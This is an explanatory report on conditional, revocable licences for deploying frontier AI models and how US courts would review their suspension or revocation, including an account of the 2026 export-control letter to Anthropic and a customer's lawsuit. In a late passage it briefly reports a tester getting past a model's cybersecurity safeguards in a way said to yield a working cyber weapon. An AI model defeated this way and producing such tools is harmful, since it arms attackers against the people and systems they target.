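# Revocable, conditional licences for frontier AI deployment and how they hold up in court

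## What a revocable licence is and how courts review its loss

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Governments license airlines, medicines, nuclear reactors, banks and broadcasters. In most of these industries the permission is conditional, so the holder keeps it only while meeting stated duties, and the regulator can take it away. Since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have proposed the same arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company would need a licence to deploy such a model, which means making it available for use inside the company, through an online service or by releasing its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that let anyone who has them run the model). The company would lose the licence, temporarily or permanently, if stated events occurred.

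Whether that loss would survive a court challenge depends mostly on administrative law, the rules that govern official decisions. Judges have almost never had to decide this for AI, so the evidence comes largely from other licensed industries and, to a lesser extent, from the 2026 disputes between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A condition is a duty the licence holder must keep meeting, such as reporting accidents. A trigger is an event or finding, stated in advance, that allows or requires the regulator to act against the licence. Breach of a condition is usually a trigger, but a trigger need not involve a breach. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable certificates, lists four grounds for withdrawing one: a material incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, and a regulator's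 decision to update its thresholds. A developer that met every condition could still lose its certificate on the last ground. Suspension withdraws a licence temporarily, and revocation withdraws it with no set date for its return. Either is a penalty, like a fine, when the regulator imposes it for a breach.

### Registrations, orders and voluntary tests

A developer that needs a licence cannot release its model until officials approve it. Under a registration duty, the developer can go ahead once it has given the state the required information. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register but not to get approval for their models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state may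 pursue a company that fails to register. Penalties under the Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the US statute that governs how most federal agencies act and how courts review them, defines "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission. If it were unlawful to deploy a frontier model without a federal "registration", and an agency could refuse or cancel that registration, it would probably count as a licence whatever Congress called it.

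A one-off order stops a particular model that was lawful until then. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses, was such an order. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would set a procedure for these orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there. The bill would also create revocable licences, but for the auditors who check the largest developers. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the government would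 have to revoke an auditor's licence if it found, among other things, that an audit plan was materially misleading or that new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete.

Voluntary tests are harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies under it, as Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that licensing now exists in practice despite the disclaimer. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6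 model only as a limited preview for selected partners, because the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, drew the same conclusion from the Anthropic order alone.

That seems a fair description of who held the power, but legally the arrangement was less than a licence, since OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6 and broke no rule by not asking for it. The difference would matter in court. A company that loses a licence can show a judge the licence's terms and the order stating which one it broke, while a company that holds back at an official's request has much less to show.

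### Who has proposed licensing, and the objections

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework in 2023 that called for licences for advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, wrote that the main reason to prefer a licence to liability is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, which could be severe for some models. Smith divided AI development into hardware, training and deployment, and showed that each stage could have its own licence. Microsoft might need one for the data centre, while OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A deployment licence alone would come too late for a model that a foreign state steals during training, but a regulator could make that licence depend on how the company had trained and secured the model. Smith also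 suggested making the licence conditional on safety evaluations before and after launch, and on monitoring of users' inputs and the model's outputs.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the wider term "approval regulation" for any scheme that requires a company to demonstrate safety before marketing a product. Their models are three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical research through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permissions to build and run a reactor, along with built-in features to prevent accidents. All three agencies can also withdraw their approvals, so courts have had to decide what makes a withdrawal lawful.

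The most far-reaching American proposal is a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers of other advanced models would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls this the "corporate death penalty" and never uses the word licence, though the scheme is one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also supports licensing but would begin with a milder step, supervision of laboratories by contract. It concedes that a contract cannot bind unwilling laboratories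 and that durable oversight will need a statute with licensing and sanctions.

Other federal drafts of 2026 would let the government block models but would not require licences. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted this power alongside a duty of care for AI firms. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (The Straits Times) describes a draft that Anthropic circulated in October. Under that draft, Washington could block a model over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval.

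Critics' first objection to licensing is that the analogies may not hold. Carpenter (2024) examined approval modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's and found the fit weak in several places. The regulated product is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain to put probabilities on, the risks may spread from one system to another, and many companies share the work of building and running a model. A drug keeps its formula after approval, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, and someone must then decide whether the old licence covers the new version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would avoid that problem by regulating large developers rather than individual models.

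Smith, who favours licensing, accepts that heavy requirements could entrench a few powerful firms and that government lacks the expertise to write good requirements. Mark and Scher, also sympathetic to licensing, think approval regulation would probably survive a constitutional challenge. They worry more that agency procedure may be too slow for the technology.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that an AI licensing agency would punish companies that are out of political favour, especially where their products can create expressive content. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, makes much the same complaint about the informal system of 2026. It still wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That seems the better answer to the fear of retaliation, because officials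 have already shown that they can find other tools to punish a company, and a licence with written conditions for revocation at least gives a judge a standard for reviewing the decision.

### Whether any country requires one

In late November 2026, no US federal law required a licence to deploy a frontier model. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm overview available at the time, describes the federal measures as largely voluntary and notes that bills that would create powers to suspend or shut down models have not yet become law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, had got only as far as committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

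Several plans but no licence emerged in the weeks after early October. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate security, evaluation and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, under a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation or start date.

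California followed within days. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations for state-set safety standards and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The order would take effect at once, while a court reviewed it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

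The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). None of these duties requires a provider to obtain permission before releasing a model.

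China comes closest to requiring a licence, so it would be too strong to claim that no country requires anything like one. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that can sway public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they must clear this process before a public launch. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes such a gate as already in place. The 2023 rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

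### An invented licence for Model M

An invented example makes the legal questions easier to follow. No government has issued the licence described here, and Model M does not exist. Suppose that a federal agency allows a developer to deploy Model M unless:

- (A) the model completes a reference cyberattack exercise in at least half of test runs;
- (B) the model causes at least $100 million of damage; or
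- (C) the developer fails to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

If any of these happens, the agency may suspend or revoke the licence. Only trigger C involves a condition, meaning a duty that the developer can keep or break. Trigger A depends on what the model can do in a test, and trigger B on what it has done in the world. Even a careful developer could set off either. The 72 hours match New York's reporting deadline. The $100 million is a tenth of the property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so much less damage would set off trigger B. The wording is loose, as first drafts of real licences often are. For example, it is unclear whether a test run counts if a human operator gives the model a hint halfway through, or when the 72 hours start.

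### How a US court divides the challenge

Suppose now that the agency revokes the licence and the developer sues. Judicial review is the court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful, and it is narrower than most people expect. The judge does not decide afresh whether Model M is too dangerous to use. Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a court must set a federal decision aside, and lawyers sort a challenge under them into questions of law, fact, procedure and discretion. How much deference the agency gets, meaning how much weight the court gives to its view instead of deciding the point afresh, depends on the kind of question. (A licence from New York or California would go through state law, which differs in detail.)

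| Kind of question | Example from Model M | How closely the court looks |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Does the statute let the agency revoke a licence over a test result? | The court decides for itself |
| Fact | Did the model complete the exercise in half of the runs? | The court asks whether a reasonable person could find so on the evidence |
| Procedure | Did the developer get the notice and hearing that the law requires? | The court checks for itself, but overlooks harmless errors |
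| Discretion | Why revoke the licence when a suspension was available? | The court asks whether the agency reasoned its way to the choice |

Courts have given agencies little deference on questions of law since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret a statute for themselves even where it is ambiguous. A developer who challenges the agency's procedure must usually show that the error could have changed the outcome. The court also may not demand procedural steps beyond those the law requires. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a dispute over nuclear reactor licensing, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had faulted the regulator's procedures as inadequate even though they met the statutory minimum.

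The two sides will dispute whether a question is one of law or fact, and much of the result can depend on who wins that preliminary argument. In the test run with the hint, the developer will say that the issue is what "completes" means, which is a question of law for the judge to decide. The agency will say that its engineers made a factual finding about how the exercise went, and that the finding was technical, a kind to which courts tend to give extra deference.

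Courts reviewing an agency's use of discretion ask whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", in the words of the APA. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The US road safety agency had required car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then learned that the makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, mostly of a type that passengers could detach and leave detached. The agency decided that the requirement might save few lives and cancelled it. The Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful because, even if the agency was right about detachable belts, it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

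Courts still apply a list of faults from *State Farm*. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs against the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. *State Farm* concerned a general rule, but in *Allentown Mack* (1998) the Supreme Court required the same reasoned decision-making when an agency decides an individual case. Suppose Model M fails the exercise and the developer offers to switch off the features that let the model attack networks. An agency that revoked the licence without discussing the offer would repeat the airbag mistake from *State Farm*. If the agency discussed the offer and rejected it because users could switch the features back on, the revocation would be much more likely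 to be upheld, even by a judge who would have accepted the offer. Courts also tend to leave the choice of penalty to the agency once it has explained its decision.

Courts apply the substantial evidence test to an agency's findings of fact when a statute entitles the developer to a formal hearing on a record. The test is less strict than its name implies. In *Consolidated Edison* (1938), the Supreme Court defined substantial evidence as relevant evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". In *Universal Camera* (1951), it added that the reviewing court must consider the whole record, including evidence against the agency's findings.

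Suppose the agency counts 20 of Model M's 40 test runs as successes, a rate of 50 per cent. The developer's expert testifies that two of the 20 relied on a password that the testers had accidentally left in the system. Without those two, the rate is 45 per cent and trigger A is not met. The judge may find the expert more persuasive, but that is not enough to overturn the finding if the agency addressed the testimony and a reasonable person could still have counted 20 successes.

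The agency must meet a higher standard than the one the court applies when reviewing its findings. At a formal hearing, the agency must find that the trigger was more likely met than not, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the case of a fund manager whom the securities regulator had barred from the industry. If no statute requires a formal hearing, the court reviews the findings under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In a 1984 opinion by the future Justice Antonin Scalia, the federal appeals court in Washington said that this test requires the same factual support as the substantial-evidence test. But substantial evidence must come from the hearing record, where the other side has had the chance to answer it.

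### The reasons and record of the day

A court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. This is the *Chenery* rule, named after two Supreme Court decisions about the same company. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a plan to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let those shares count in the new company, saying that principles from earlier court decisions required the refusal. In 1943 the Supreme Court disagreed that those decisions required it and set the order aside. The Commission might well have had good reasons based on its experience of the industry, but it had not given them, and the Court would not supply them. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for its own reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

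Suppose the agency revokes Model M's licence under trigger A alone, and the test turns out in court to be worthless. The agency's lawyers then point out that the developer also reported an incident late, on the fifth day, which meets trigger C. Under the rule, the court cannot uphold the revocation on that ground. It can only send the matter back to the agency, which may begin again under trigger C, as the Commission did. If the agency had relied on both triggers in its original order and stated that either was enough, the revocation would have a good chance of surviving because of the late report.

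The evidence, like the reasons, is fixed when the agency makes its decision. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal banking official had refused to let applicants open a new bank, and a lower court wanted to hear the evidence afresh. The Supreme Court told it to use the administrative record, the documents and evidence the official had when he decided. An agency therefore cannot make up for a weak record with a better test carried out after the lawsuit began. Nor can the developer defeat the revocation by showing that it has since repaired the model. It must take that evidence to the agency and ask for the licence back.

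Courts will look beyond the official record when there is strong reason to suspect that the stated reasons are a pretence. A developer could use this exception to argue that a revocation was political retaliation, as critics fear. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court compared this explanation with evidence of how the decision was made, found the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back. The developer of Model M would need similar evidence, such as messages showing that officials had settled on revocation before anyone ran the test. Hostile remarks by a politician would probably not be enough on their own.

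## Finding the legal power to license and to revoke

An agency will lose in court if no statute allowed it to revoke the licence, even if it acted honestly and compiled a full record. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a licensing scheme needs at least the powers to forbid deployment without a licence, attach conditions, and revoke the licence. The power to require a licence does not automatically include the power to revoke it. In *United States v. Seatrain Lines* (1947), the Interstate Commerce Commission had certified a shipping company to carry goods generally and then tried to substitute a narrower certificate. Congress had let the Commission revoke road hauliers' certificates but had given it no such power over shipping lines. The Supreme Court held that the Commission could not take back any part of a certificate that had become final.

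Agencies have some implied power to correct their own mistakes, but they cannot rely on it where Congress has set a procedure for doing so. The Food and Drug Administration cleared a knee implant for sale, then decided the clearance was a mistake and withdrew it. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the withdrawal unlawful, because Congress had created a separate process for reclassifying medical devices and the agency had not used it.

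Section 558(b) of the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* sets the general rule that an agency may impose a sanction or issue a substantive order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The Act defines "sanction" broadly enough to cover all three powers, since it includes requiring a licence, suspending or revoking one, and imposing any other condition that affects a person's freedom.

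Suppose the statute behind Model M's licence lets the agency revoke it "for violation of its terms". Those words cover trigger C, late reporting, but probably not triggers A and B, which need no breach. Congress closed this gap for nuclear reactors in section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revoke a licence over newly revealed facts that would have justified refusing it, whether or not the operator is at fault. Under a clause like that, the agency could revoke Model M's licence over a bad test result after launch, provided it could have refused the licence for the same result before launch.

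### What Congress can leave to the agency

The two sides will disagree about what the statute's words mean, and under *Loper Bright* the judge decides. In that case, the federal fisheries agency required some herring boat owners to carry observers and pay for them. The statute allowed the agency to require observers and made owners pay in a few stated situations, but it did not mention payment in the herring fishery. Lower courts had accepted the agency's reading because it was reasonable, as the 1984 precedent *Chevron* required. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the case back for the lower courts to find the best reading themselves. A statute that let a regulator place evaluators inside an AI company, without mentioning who pays them, would be open to the same challenge.

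An agency still has wide latitude where Congress expressly gives it discretion. The Court's examples in *Loper Bright* were statutes that let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or apply a flexible standard such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. If Model M's statute barred licences for models with "dangerous cyber capability" without defining the term, a judge could conclude that completing an exercise in half of test runs is not dangerous enough. If Congress added "as the Secretary defines by regulation", the Secretary could choose the 50 per cent threshold, and the developer would have to show that the choice was unreasonable or outside the authority Congress had delegated.

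The Supreme Court made this distinction again in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway in Utah. It reversed a lower court for second-guessing how much environmental analysis the regulator had done, and explained that courts should defer to agencies on such choices even after *Loper Bright*. But flexible wording has limits too. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants' toxic emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the agency could not call regulation appropriate without considering its cost.

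The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts rarely find that it hasn't. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for giving the executive too much power in only one year, 1935. In 1943 it upheld a power to license broadcasters in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Three justices wanted a stricter rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but the other six upheld a telecoms subsidy fund even though Congress had required it to raise enough money for stated purposes without setting a maximum charge.

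The six justices also allowed a private company to calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. Several AI licensing proposals similarly rely on outside evaluators. If a private laboratory's test result automatically cancelled Model M's licence, the developer would have a serious argument that Congress had given government power to a private body. If the agency could reject the result, the scheme would probably survive that challenge.

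### Major questions after the tariff case

A developer will usually get more help from the major questions doctrine. Courts applying it expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on it to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act. An agency that began licensing the whole frontier AI industry under an old statute would face much the same objection, because the power would be new and costly, and members of Congress have proposed licensing several times but Congress has not passed it.

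The major questions doctrine is less certain to help when the government invokes national security. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court considered worldwide tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the word did not cover tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

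A developer that challenges a national security order therefore cannot count on five justices to support the doctrine. It can point out that six justices, though their reasoning differed, declined to read a general verb as granting a sweeping power. These objections would not apply to a new statute that forbade anyone to deploy a frontier model without a licence, because the authorisation would be clear.

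### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used an older statute to control frontier models. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

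Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic models already in use. Anthropic had never needed a licence before, so there was none to revoke. He used an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. These letters privately notify a company that certain exports now need a licence, and BIS can send them without first writing a rule. It had often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

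Lutnick cited two main provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by telling a person that an export needs a licence. An export control expert believed that the department had never used this power, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

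The letter fits neither provision neatly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction covered Canadian programmers as well as Russian intelligence officers. He mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models but did not explain how. The statute gives the government power over an emerging technology only after the government has identified it through a process that involves other departments and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it.

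According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may well be right about sign-off, but that does not explain how the two models came to count as an identified emerging technology.

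The newsletter Transformer argued that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If officials did intend to keep the model from Americans, Lutnick was using a power over exports to control domestic deployment, and he had cited no authority for that control.

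The government withdrew the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

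### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions concern exports, so Lutnick's authority over ordinary users depended on whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a prompt. The user sends and receives text over the internet, while the model stays on a server. Under the 2018 Act, sending an item out of the country is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

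How well export law fits depends on what the government wants to control. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. A control on dangerous answers is arguable, because the export regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Lutnick ordered a control on all foreign use of the model, which is the hardest of the three to defend.

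BIS's past statements count against him. In a 2016 rule, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. After *Loper Bright* a court may still give some weight to an agency's reading, especially a long-standing and consistent one. On this point the consistent reading favoured Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. This is weaker evidence, because one chamber's vote in 2026 does little to show what Congress meant in 2018.

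The government could reply that use can amount to release because of distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not turn access to object code into a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for access to a model.

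The government's better argument concerns dangerous answers, because the user does receive them. It would still have trouble supporting this letter. Lutnick named the two models but no particular kinds of answer, and he identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. He would also have needed to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, since otherwise there was no reason to block the harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a tester had got past the safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the same method had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

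BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign companies' remote use of American computing power takes a more conventional approach. It requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licence attaches to the chips, so BIS does not have to argue that using a computer from abroad is itself an export.

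Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule formally removed a control on model weights in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, although many accounts treat it as having ended in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule and not enforce it. A future attempt to control a frontier model's weights will need a new rule or another letter.

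### Legion's lawsuit and the claims that remain

Anthropic, which was already fighting a separate Pentagon blacklisting in court, chose to negotiate over the export letter, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Fable 5, and the shutdown cut off its developers in Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

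According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA's Berman Amendment protects from control. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, or on the preliminary questions of whether a customer could sue and how the withdrawal affected the case.

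Two of Legion's claims would have been weak anyway. One invoked the Berman Amendment, which limits the president's powers under IEEPA, but Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no equivalent clause. The other was brought under the APA, but section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's functions under the 2018 Act from the APA's main procedural sections and all its provisions on judicial review, with two exceptions. One exception preserves a formal hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty. The exemption also allows BIS to put a rule into force before taking comments.

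The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act severely weakens a developer's lawsuit. The developer cannot rely on section 558(b), which bans unauthorised sanctions, or seek review for arbitrary decisions under *State Farm*. The developer also loses section 706, the main basis for *Loper Bright*, and with it the strongest argument that the judge must adopt the best reading of the statute.

Courts can hear constitutional claims even when the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not allow a challenge to the decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed Central Intelligence Agency employee could not use the APA to challenge his dismissal but could still argue that it violated the Constitution. An AI developer might similarly claim that officials had restricted its speech, retaliated against it for criticising them, or taken away its business without due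 process.

A developer can also claim that the department acted entirely outside its powers, or *ultra vires*. The closest precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), brought by a Chinese yarn maker that the Commerce Department had put on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the claim even though the 2018 Act ruled out an APA challenge. But the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear statutory command, and the court thought it unlikely to succeed. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about a licence to store nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

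Under the stricter test, a developer could therefore persuade the judge that answering a prompt is not an export and still lose, because the judge might decide that the point was open to reasonable dispute and leave the order in place. In an ordinary APA case, persuading the judge on that point would be enough to win. Legion's strongest argument was probably that the department took none of the steps required to identify an emerging technology before controlling it. If that is right, the omission looks much more like a plain violation than a disputed reading of "release" does.

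A developer could instead ignore the letter and defend itself when the government sought penalties. The government would then have to prove that an unlicensed export took place. Few companies would take that risk, because the penalties Lutnick threatened included criminal ones.

### The executive order that disclaims licensing

The government had chosen a voluntary approach only ten days before the letter. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, which is legally important, but the president could not have created one by order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The consultant De Mooy (2026) makes the same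 point about frontier AI in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. An executive order cannot create new penalties or licences unless it enforces a power that a statute already grants.

So an agency that punished a developer for skipping the review could not defend itself by citing the order, and the developer would quote the disclaimer to the judge. The agency would need another source of legal power. Kessler suggested one at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

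A developer that received an export letter after declining the review could cite that remark to argue that the government was enforcing a supposedly voluntary scheme and had no real concern about foreign military intelligence. But because it couldn't sue under the APA, it would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. It would also have trouble proving that it had met the government's standard, because De Mooy reports that the White House has decided to keep the review framework secret.

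### Choosing a source for the power

Officials who want a revocable licence for frontier models could stretch a power they already have, ask Congress for a new one, or get the developer to agree. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before the 2026 disputes, surveyed existing powers and concluded that they could not support a full licensing regime. It ranked the export rules second in relevance, behind the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The president might use that Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety requirements. The memorandum described this as unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive, because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. *West Virginia* would be the obvious precedent against it.

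Treasury's sanctions powers under IEEPA look better in some ways, because the statute expressly mentions licences and the department's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment limits these powers, and a developer would argue that a model's answers are the kind of information it protects.

Despite the memorandum's ranking, export control now looks like the strongest existing power, partly because the APA exemption makes a challenge so difficult. But it is a poor basis for a general deployment licence because it concerns foreign recipients and so cannot directly stop a company from serving Americans. The regulations also generally exclude software that anyone may freely obtain, so they would do little to stop a developer from publishing its weights. If an official has to use this power, a narrow order would be easier to defend than one like Lutnick's. It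 could cover the weights, or answers that help build a named controlled item, and apply only to the countries listed in the military intelligence regulation.

A new statute would remove most of the risk that a court finds the agency lacks the power to license or revoke. Lawsuits would then be about whether a trigger was met and whether the agency reasoned properly, and courts defer more to agencies on those questions. The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks a regime set by Congress would be more predictable than the system of 2026.

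The statute has to be specific about the agency's powers, however. For Model M, Congress would need to forbid deployment without a licence, state the purposes for which the agency may attach conditions, and allow revocation for a dangerous test result or a serious harm as well as for a breach. Congress should also let the agency define the technical terms by regulation, because the tests will change faster than Congress can amend a statute. The statute would need to cover models already on the market, or their developers would argue, as Anthropic could have done, that they never needed a licence.

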